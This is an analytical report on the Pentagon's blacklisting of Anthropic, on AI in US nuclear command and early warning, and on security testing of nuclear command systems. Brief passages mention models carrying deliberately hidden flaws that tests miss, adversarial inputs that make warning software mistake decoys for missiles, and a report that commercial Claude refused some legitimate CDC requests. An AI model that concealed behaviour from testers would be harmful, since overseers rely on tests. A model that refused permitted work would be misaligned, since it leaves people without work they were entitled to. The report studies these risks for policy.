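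Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.

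Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had just described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile company when he emailed Amodei a new draft contract the next morning. He wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### The missile question

According to Klare, Michael asked during the negotiations whether Anthropic would oppose the use of Claude in nuclear operations, such as helping to shoot down enemy missiles, and Amodei reportedly said it would not. But in a later sworn statement, Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. Lin's summary of the statement does not mention missiles, so the two accounts may concern different exchanges.

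Anthropic's limits probably would not have applied to shooting down an incoming missile. They covered *lethal* autonomous warfare, and an interceptor that destroys a warhead kills nobody. Officers could not sensibly wait for a supplier's permission with a missile half an hour away, but they would not have had to, because Anthropic had no means of switching off a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. They could have used it first and argued about the contract afterwards.

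The question matters more months or years before an attack, when engineers are choosing components for a missile-defence system. A careful engineer would avoid a model whose use in an emergency might be legally disputed. That is a good reason to demand clear terms for missile defence or to buy another model, but it does not require the supplier to accept every other lawful use.

### The Pentagon's evidence of a risk

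Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

The evidence for these claims was weak. The "approval role" referred to the phone calls for exceptions. The questioning was a remark by one Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic provided unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

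Government lawyers then changed their argument, saying that Anthropic might deliver a future version of Claude with hidden flaws. This is a more serious worry, because tests can miss deliberately concealed behaviour. But it applies to every supplier of large AI models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. Its case therefore rested on the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

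The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Justice Department lawyers told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account from the law firm Wiley. Officials also continued to discuss work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

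### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin's court, in San Francisco, heard the challenge under a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. An article in Lawfare traces that law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to compromise Pentagon networks. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) took the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

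In the early rulings, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the circuit's judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a conflict. MeriTalk reported that the rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

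On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also held that the procurement law is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

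Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thought she had underrated the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a sound reason to stop buying from a company, but a much weaker reason to penalize its business with everyone else.

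On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

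Both rulings can stand for now because the two courts applied different laws. They are harder to reconcile on constitutional questions, since Lin found violations and the Washington majority found none. The Washington ruling matters more for the armed forces because it keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels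 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a prediction.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but those suppliers' terms differ from one another. xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work in February, with no publicly known exceptions. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published part of the text. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In March OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly agreed in April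 to allow use for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly describes the model as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

OpenAI's clause on weapons resembles Anthropic's, but its limits come from the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI has argued that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so the limits would stay in place if the Pentagon later relaxed its rules. Even so, the clause would allow a weapon to select its own targets if it had passed the senior reviews in the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

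OpenAI's technical arrangements may restrict use more. The company said it would keep its models on cloud servers, behind safety filters that it runs itself, and would not install them on devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre, although the model could still choose the drone's target before take-off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Amodei, in a message to his staff, had dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was taking over his company's work.

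### The contract clauses in Memorandum 11

In June the White House turned the Pentagon's complaint into policy for all national security agencies. Under Memorandum 11, they must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also ensure that no company can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

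The rule makes technical sense, because an enemy who broke into a supplier's network might find the same off switch. A fixed copy of a model on the Pentagon's own systems already complies, and Claude ran this way. OpenAI's published arrangement fits the rule less easily, because a filter the company controls could block a soldier's request.

It is less clear whether the rule forbids contractual limits like Anthropic's. The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use", and a contractual limit cannot stop a program from running. But a supplier might ask a court to enforce the limit, or end the contract over a breach, and officials could regard either as a power to prevent use.

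A second clause directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. It also covers subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract for default, when the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. A single refusal during negotiations does not look like a repeated pattern, but the memorandum does not define what counts as one. It also gives companies no right to enforce it in court.

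Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires the relationship, such as for urgent operations or testing. They must report each exception to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. This procedure is more proportionate than the measures taken against Anthropic because it ends the government's own dealings with a company without calling it a saboteur or telling others to avoid it.

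### What a supplier's limit can achieve

A supplier can detect almost no breaches of its usage limits on a classified network. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude assigned the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The company would have had to learn of a breach from a leak, a news report or a contractor. Asking a contractor can also damage relations with the Pentagon, which cited one such question as a sign of hostility.

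Training the model to refuse forbidden work avoids the need to monitor users, but the purpose of the work is often unclear from the request. A request to find the lorries in a photograph is the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or an armed drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

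A contractual limit depends mostly on the customer's willingness to obey it. It has some value in a large bureaucracy, where lawyers read contracts before engineers build systems, but it offers little protection against officials who are determined to ignore it and can keep the evidence secret.

A company's limit may not delay the military's work for long if a rival accepts the job. In 2018 Google gave up its part in Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video for targets, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir took over, and Maven grew into a much larger targeting system. The Pentagon replaced Claude faster. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported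 that in September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, which will weaken each supplier's bargaining position.

Suppliers would have more influence if they all insisted on the same limit. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies signed contracts. The penalties against Anthropic make a common position less likely. Anthropic estimated that together they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

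Anthropic's refusal made the terms of these contracts a public issue. Within months, Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reported that the Senate committee's draft drew on Kelly's bill, but that its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the senators' other proposals. Limits passed by Congress would be chosen by elected officials and would apply no matter which company supplied the model.

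## Human control in nuclear command as AI is added

People who disagree about most military uses of AI tend to agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much software should do before and after that decision. Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that outsiders do not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The public evidence is mostly about what officers want.

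### What officers want AI to do

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that US missile warning is already partly automatic, though people still interpret what the satellites and radars detect. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Such software can report a missile that does not exist, which might start an unnecessary emergency conference with the president. It can also dismiss a real one, which would waste minutes the president needs. Adjusting the software to make one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

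People still make the assessment, the judgement about whether a track is part of an attack, but the Pentagon wants software to do more of the work behind it. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call to companies that closed in September 2026, sought a program to merge radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats and display the result within five seconds. Its alerts, each with a confidence score, could go to an analyst or feed automated workflows. The notice does not mention nuclear command, but missile-warning staff are plausible users. Errors in merged data can be hard to spot. An officer who sees a launch on the satellite feed and nothing on the radar has a reason to doubt the warning. If the screen shows only one track marked "87 per cent", the officer may never learn that the sensors disagreed.

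Computers have helped plan nuclear strikes for decades. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, wanted AI to make planning much faster. He said in November 2024 that if a president asked for something new, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*). Staff have weeks to find a mistake in a plan in peacetime, but in a crisis they might not notice that an option sends bombers through an ally's air defences, or that the software has left out a less destructive choice.

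Cotton also wanted AI to help advise leaders. He said in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", and he told senators the following March that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, wrote in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statements. A decision aid may fall outside the formal procedures, but it could still mislead a president. For example, if it underestimated the enemy's likely retaliation, it might rank a reckless option first, and the president would have no time to redo the estimate.

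Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, expects AI to pick the fastest and most secure path for sending orders from the president to the forces. He argued that a human operator cannot tell which of many routes an enemy has compromised. Bad routing could delay an order, including an order to stop, but it could not by itself create a valid launch order, because crews check the codes. The risk of delay would grow if commanders came to rely on one chosen route instead of sending the same order over several channels at once.

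Maintenance is the least controversial use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wants AI to predict failures and plan upgrades. A wrong prediction will usually waste a spare part or a day's work, though it could do more harm if the same error took many radios out of service at once. Herbert Lin adds personnel vetting, in which software could flag staff for human review if their finances or conduct raise doubts about their reliability.

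Lin lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including low stakes, enough time for people to review the output, a known right answer to compare it with, and the ability to carry on if the AI fails. Maintenance meets nearly all of these conditions, but attack assessment meets very few because the stakes are extremely high, people have only minutes, and the right answer may not be clear until the expected time of impact.

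### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice behind a decision. In October 2024 the administration made this a rule for agencies in a framework accompanying its memorandum on AI and national security. Memorandum 11 replaced that memorandum in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the rule is still in force.

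Under President Trump, officers have repeated a narrower promise. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said in March 2025 that a human would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and "that human will be the president". He did not say who or what would assess the warning of an attack.

Congress also stated as US policy, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A president cannot repeal that provision alone, but it sets no penalty and leaves "compromise" undefined. The Senate committee's ban on letting AI decide to launch was still a proposal on 8 December 2026.

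On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government has publicly renounced this understanding, but it is not binding and includes no means of checking compliance. It is also narrower than the 2022 American promise because it covers only the decision itself.

Britain promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That year it also joined France and the United States in promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, though their joint paper does not mention AI. Lin's list of national pledges includes none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

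The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) tried to broaden these promises. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association reported that the assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

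Those votes do not show that nuclear states want machines to launch weapons. The resolution takes note of pledges by four of these states, three of which voted against it. It also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and asks governments to inform others about their safeguards. Some states may have opposed these provisions for reasons unrelated to AI. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, values the resolution mainly as a platform for further dialogue. Parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons later called for human control of nuclear command, on 4 December 2026, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

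### A human decision on machine-selected information

Lin imagines a warning chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no people in between. He argues that this would technically keep a human in the loop, although the leader would have nothing else to base a decision on. The chain would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording but would probably break the 2022 American promise, because processing the warning is an action critical to informing the president. Lin is right, though, that governments have not made clear how far back "the loop" extends.

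Software that selects which reports people read can influence a decision as much as software that recommends one. Suppose 400 intelligence reports arrive in an hour and software shows an analyst only the ten it ranks highest. The report ranked fortieth explains that the enemy's missile crews are on a scheduled exercise. The analyst, the adviser and the president may all think carefully about the ten reports, but none of them will see the report about the exercise, which would have changed their minds.

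Shanahan's main worry is that AI used outside the nuclear command system may influence nuclear decisions. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about conventional forces, and a colleague might then copy the summary into a nuclear briefing. By the time the president reads it, nobody in the room may know that AI shaped it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That rule would be useful and take little effort to follow, although disclosure would not show the president what the software left out.

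Human staff have always filtered information for leaders, sometimes badly. But a president can question an adviser, and two advisers will often make different mistakes. Two offices that use the same model may make the same mistake, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation. One reason Neuman gave for keeping a human in the loop is that the output may not show that the data was corrupted. This is a good reason only if the human can see more than the output. An officer who can check each sensor's raw data and call the radar site has a real chance of catching the error.

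### Why most alarms may be false

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system observes 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and missile tests, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It will raise one false alarm a year on average. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and the system would always detect it, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack.

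Over a thousand years, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about 0.1 per cent. In general, if *N* is the number of harmless events a year, *f* the share of them that cause false alarms, *p* the yearly chance of attack and *d* the chance of detecting one, the probability that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + *Nf*). The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99.99 per cent of harmless events correctly, and an officer who had heard only that figure might think an alarm was almost certainly real.

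Better software would help a great deal, as would a second sensor. These results use the same invented numbers:

| Change to the system | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Software removes 99% of false alarms | 0.01 | 9% |
| An independent second sensor rejects 99.9% of them | 0.001 | 50% |
| The same second sensor, but 1% of false alarms come from a fault that fools both | 0.011 | 8% |

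The last row shows that a fault shared by both sensors removes most of the benefit of the second one, even if it causes only one false alarm in a hundred. If one AI program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the program could introduce such a fault.

A crisis also changes the chance that an alarm is real. If the chance of attack in a tense week were one in 100, the original system's alarm would have about a one-in-three chance of being real. A program that ignored politics would miss that difference. But the crisis would probably also cause more false alarms by increasing military exercises and aircraft movements, so nobody could be confident of the new figure. Alarms also vary in ways this calculation leaves out, such as the number of missiles reported.

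Testers would struggle to prove that AI had improved the system this much. As a rule of thumb, to be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below one in *n*, they need about 3*n* trials without an error. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 harmless events, or three years of observation, and showing one below one in a million would take 300 years. Simulations can supply more trials, but only of events that somebody has thought to simulate. The chance of detecting a real attack is even harder to measure, because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack.

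### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a US warning computer showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into it. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing unusual, and ended the alert within minutes. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, since a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack. That would be true if the AI read the same computer as the officers' displays, but an AI with a direct feed from the sensors could have noticed the contradiction faster than people did.

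The false alarm of June 1980 is a stronger argument for automation. A faulty chip in communications equipment made screens at American command posts show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. A program that looked for faulty equipment, which Agahi recommends, should have caught this easily, but so should much simpler error-checking without AI.

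On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then several more, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on as an attack. He knew that the system was new, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles. An AI trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have prevented the alarm, but a new satellite system would have provided few. Petrov's doubt about such a small attack came from outside the sensor data. A programmer could build the same reasoning into software, but would have to think of it beforehand, and the rule might then dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

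Soviet officials also used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that they fed it mostly data that fitted their existing fears, and that its biased results contributed to Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in November 1983. Although no sensor failed, the program made its users' suspicions seem more credible because they appeared as computer output. A modern AI system given a selective set of intelligence reports could do the same.

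People prevented disaster in all these cases, but that is weak evidence that people are reliable, because if they had failed even once, there might be nobody left to study the record. The officers of 1979 succeeded because they had independent sensors to consult, and Petrov because he was willing to distrust his machine. A later officer may find it harder to distrust software that has been right for twenty years.

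### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could prevent false alarms and leave more time to consider real ones. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also combine the result with other intelligence faster than analysts can.

AI can give the president more time to decide only by speeding up the other steps before the missile arrives. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and officials need eight minutes to confirm the warning, seven to assemble the conference and prepare options, and five to transmit and carry out an order. That leaves the president ten minutes to decide. If AI halved the time needed for the first two stages, the president would have 17.5 minutes. These numbers are also invented, but such a gain would be valuable.

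The president would benefit only by using the time saved to think or to wait for better evidence. Officials might instead come to expect an earlier decision, and Cotton's wish to "accelerate decision-making" could refer to either result. A sensible design would use the extra time to let radars confirm what the satellites detected.

An opponent's AI could reduce the time a government has to decide whether to launch. Submarines and mobile missile launchers let a country wait out an attack because they are hard to find. Shanahan and Lin warn that AI combined with better sensors might help an enemy track them. A government that feared losing these forces would feel more pressure to launch on warning, however good its own software was. Lin doubts that rivals could agree to limit such tracking, because inspectors cannot easily tell what a computer is used for.

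Changing the weapons might do more to prevent a launch on a false alarm than changing the software. Missiles in fixed silos create pressure to launch on warning because an attack could destroy them before they are used. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable missiles would have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

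### The Soviet Perimeter system

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, the best-known automated system in nuclear command. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

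Perimeter therefore kept a human in the loop, but this officer would have had very little basis for a decision. He would have been cut off from his superiors, with a machine indicating that they were probably dead. He could have refused to launch, as Petrov refused to believe his satellite warning, but he would have had much less information to support his decision.

In another respect, Perimeter was more cautious than launching on warning. It waited for signs that nuclear weapons had already exploded, and few harmless events could produce those signs on several kinds of sensor while also cutting the link to Moscow. Some analysts also argue that a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that a real attack would be answered.

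Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand", an AI-based system that could order retaliation automatically, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond. This is a serious argument about deterrence, but American submarines already make it difficult for a first strike to prevent retaliation. If attackers could cut the president off from those submarines, improving communications would be less dangerous than automating the order to retaliate.

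### Automated nuclear threats

Perimeter was meant for retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), the latter a former official who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, worry that a government might automate its nuclear weapons to coerce other states. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could mean national suicide. That prospect would not stop a computer unless somebody had programmed it to take the prospect into account. A leader who hands the decision to a computer resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

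Surveys in Britain tested the idea. Participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions Putin kept control of the nuclear weapons, and in others an AI system would automatically launch at least one if it detected a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should defy the threat.

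In a survey of 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher under the automated threat than under the explicit threat with Putin in control. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

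The results from 117 members of Parliament were mixed. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 per cent for the automated threat and 38.5 per cent for the other explicit threat, practically no difference. But their support for defying Putin was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. In their 2026 article, they report that automated threats were more credible, but they do not separate the MPs' results from the public's. The MPs were the participants closest to real decisions, and their results support only the claim that automated threats may be more effective.

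Real leaders would also know less than the survey participants, who were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Putin could announce an automated system while secretly keeping a way to stop it, and his opponents would have reason to suspect this. To convince them that he could not stop it, he would have to show them how it worked, which might also help them disable it.

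The threat could backfire. Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, increased public support for military spending and reduced public support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they suggest that target governments could weaken such threats by declaring in advance that they will not back down. That might work, but if both sides commit themselves publicly, neither can easily back down.

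The risk of a mistake is a more basic objection. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the imagined Russian system would fire at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Many other objects in the sky near a war look like these. At the invented rate of one false alarm a year, officers in a human-controlled system would have to deal with one false alarm annually, while the automated system would launch a nuclear weapon each time unless somebody had kept a way to stop it.

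## Testing nuclear command systems against AI-enabled attack

A president who makes the nuclear decision personally still needs warnings that nobody has forged and a network that will carry the order. Security tests are meant to show whether NC3 would provide both under attack by a skilled enemy. The laws requiring these tests and short official summaries of them are public, but almost none of the results are.

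The term "adversarial AI" covers two threats that need different tests. Testers prepare for an AI-enabled attack by checking whether an intruder could get into ordinary computers and networks, and whether the defenders would notice in time. They prepare for an attack on an AI component by trying to make a model err, for example by giving it misleading data about a missile track. A warning centre that adopted machine-learning software would need both kinds of test, because the software might mistake a decoy for a missile even if a red team could not break into the centre's network.

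Testers also have to check whether an attacker could block a genuine order or warning, or insert a false one. Measuring only how reliably genuine messages arrive would miss the false ones.

### The legal duty to assess NC3

General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told senators that the Pentagon needed a "more comprehensive, recurring way" to evaluate possible cyberattacks on its nuclear systems. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Needs Better Evaluation Of Potential Cyber Attacks On Nuclear Systems*, he was confident that the systems had no significant weakness but still wanted a complete test.

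Congress later required the evaluation every year. The commanders of Strategic Command and Cyber Command must jointly assess whether the nuclear command system could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other threat they identify. Their report must explain its methods and technical basis and recommend remedies, according to the law's text on FindLaw. Each commander must also state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent would work against "a top tier cyber threat". The report goes through a Pentagon oversight council and the defense secretary to the congressional defense committees. The requirement expires at the end of 2032.

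Asking each commander for a separate statement is sensible because the head of Cyber Command does not run the nuclear forces and so has less reason to be reassuring about them.

The same law requires senior Pentagon officials to brief Congress every quarter on any intrusion or suspicious incident in NC3, including break-ins at contractors that may have exposed design information. They must also report when nothing happened, so Congress cannot mistake a missed briefing for a quarter without incidents.

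Congress has also tried to make the Pentagon act on what it finds. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* show that Congress required a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the first assessment's recommendations by October 2021. Two years later it ordered a new approach to defending NC3. The approach includes "zero trust", under which a network keeps checking users and devices after they log in, and constant monitoring so that defenders can investigate quickly. A team of senior officers from across the Pentagon is responsible for the work until October 2028. Congress also receives an unedited report on each of Strategic Command's annual deterrence exercises, including any deficiencies in NC3 or in leaders' decision-making.

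The assessment law does not mention AI, but a top-tier attacker in 2026 would use it, so commanders who left it out would be assessing an outdated enemy. The law requires an assessment but does not require a live attack, so commanders could comply without ever having a red team use AI.

### What testers and auditors have reported

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), funds red teams to attack military networks during exercises and then reports on how well the defenders coped. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2023, explains why NC3 is especially hard to test. The system is in constant use and lacks the spare capacity to support operations and tests at once. It is also a mixture of old and new equipment that changes as modernisation proceeds.

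The office was therefore paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older NC3 systems, so that red teams could run tests that would be difficult on the live networks. Engineers still had to check that the copy behaved like the original, because otherwise a red team might find flaws that existed only in the copy, or miss real ones. A copy of a few systems also cannot show how they would interact with all the others.

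DOT&E reported that the Pentagon's red teams, which play the attacker in tests, had lost many experienced members over several years, partly because private companies pay more. It said replacing them would take many years. Much of the intelligence about the most capable enemies was also too highly classified for the teams to use. Both problems could make the opponent in a test weaker than the real one.

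At most of the commands assessed that year, the outer defences worked, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded. Strategic Command was one of the nine commands assessed, but the finding is general and does not establish how secure NC3 is.

The latest account, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is more encouraging. It describes continuing assessments of NC3's sensing and monitoring, and "measurable improvements" in Strategic Command's cyber defence during the exercise Global Thunder 2025. Defenders had become better at combining data from several NC3 networks. The office did not publish the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the defence was before or after the improvements.

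According to the report's list of the year's tests, Strategic Command had two assessments during exercises, one of physical security and one cooperative event, in which testers and defenders could work together. It was not among the six organisations that hosted long campaigns, which give red teams more time to explore a network quietly, as a patient enemy would. But other organisations own much of NC3, so those campaigns may have covered parts of it.

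It is doubtful that the test office can keep up. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the office lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against AI and cyber threats. An earlier annual report, summarised by OODA Loop, warned that the military was particularly unprepared for automated attacks and the spread of AI in hacking. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has since sharply cut its testing of major weapons.

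The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has published more about the management of NC3 than about its security. In July 2026, GAO reported that the Air Force's oversight and acquisition programmes for NC3 face challenges in meeting requirements (Martin, 2026). In earlier reports, GAO recommended that the Pentagon tell Congress more about costs and schedules, according to the Congressional Research Service. Delays also affect security, because old and new equipment must work together for longer and testers have to examine the combination.

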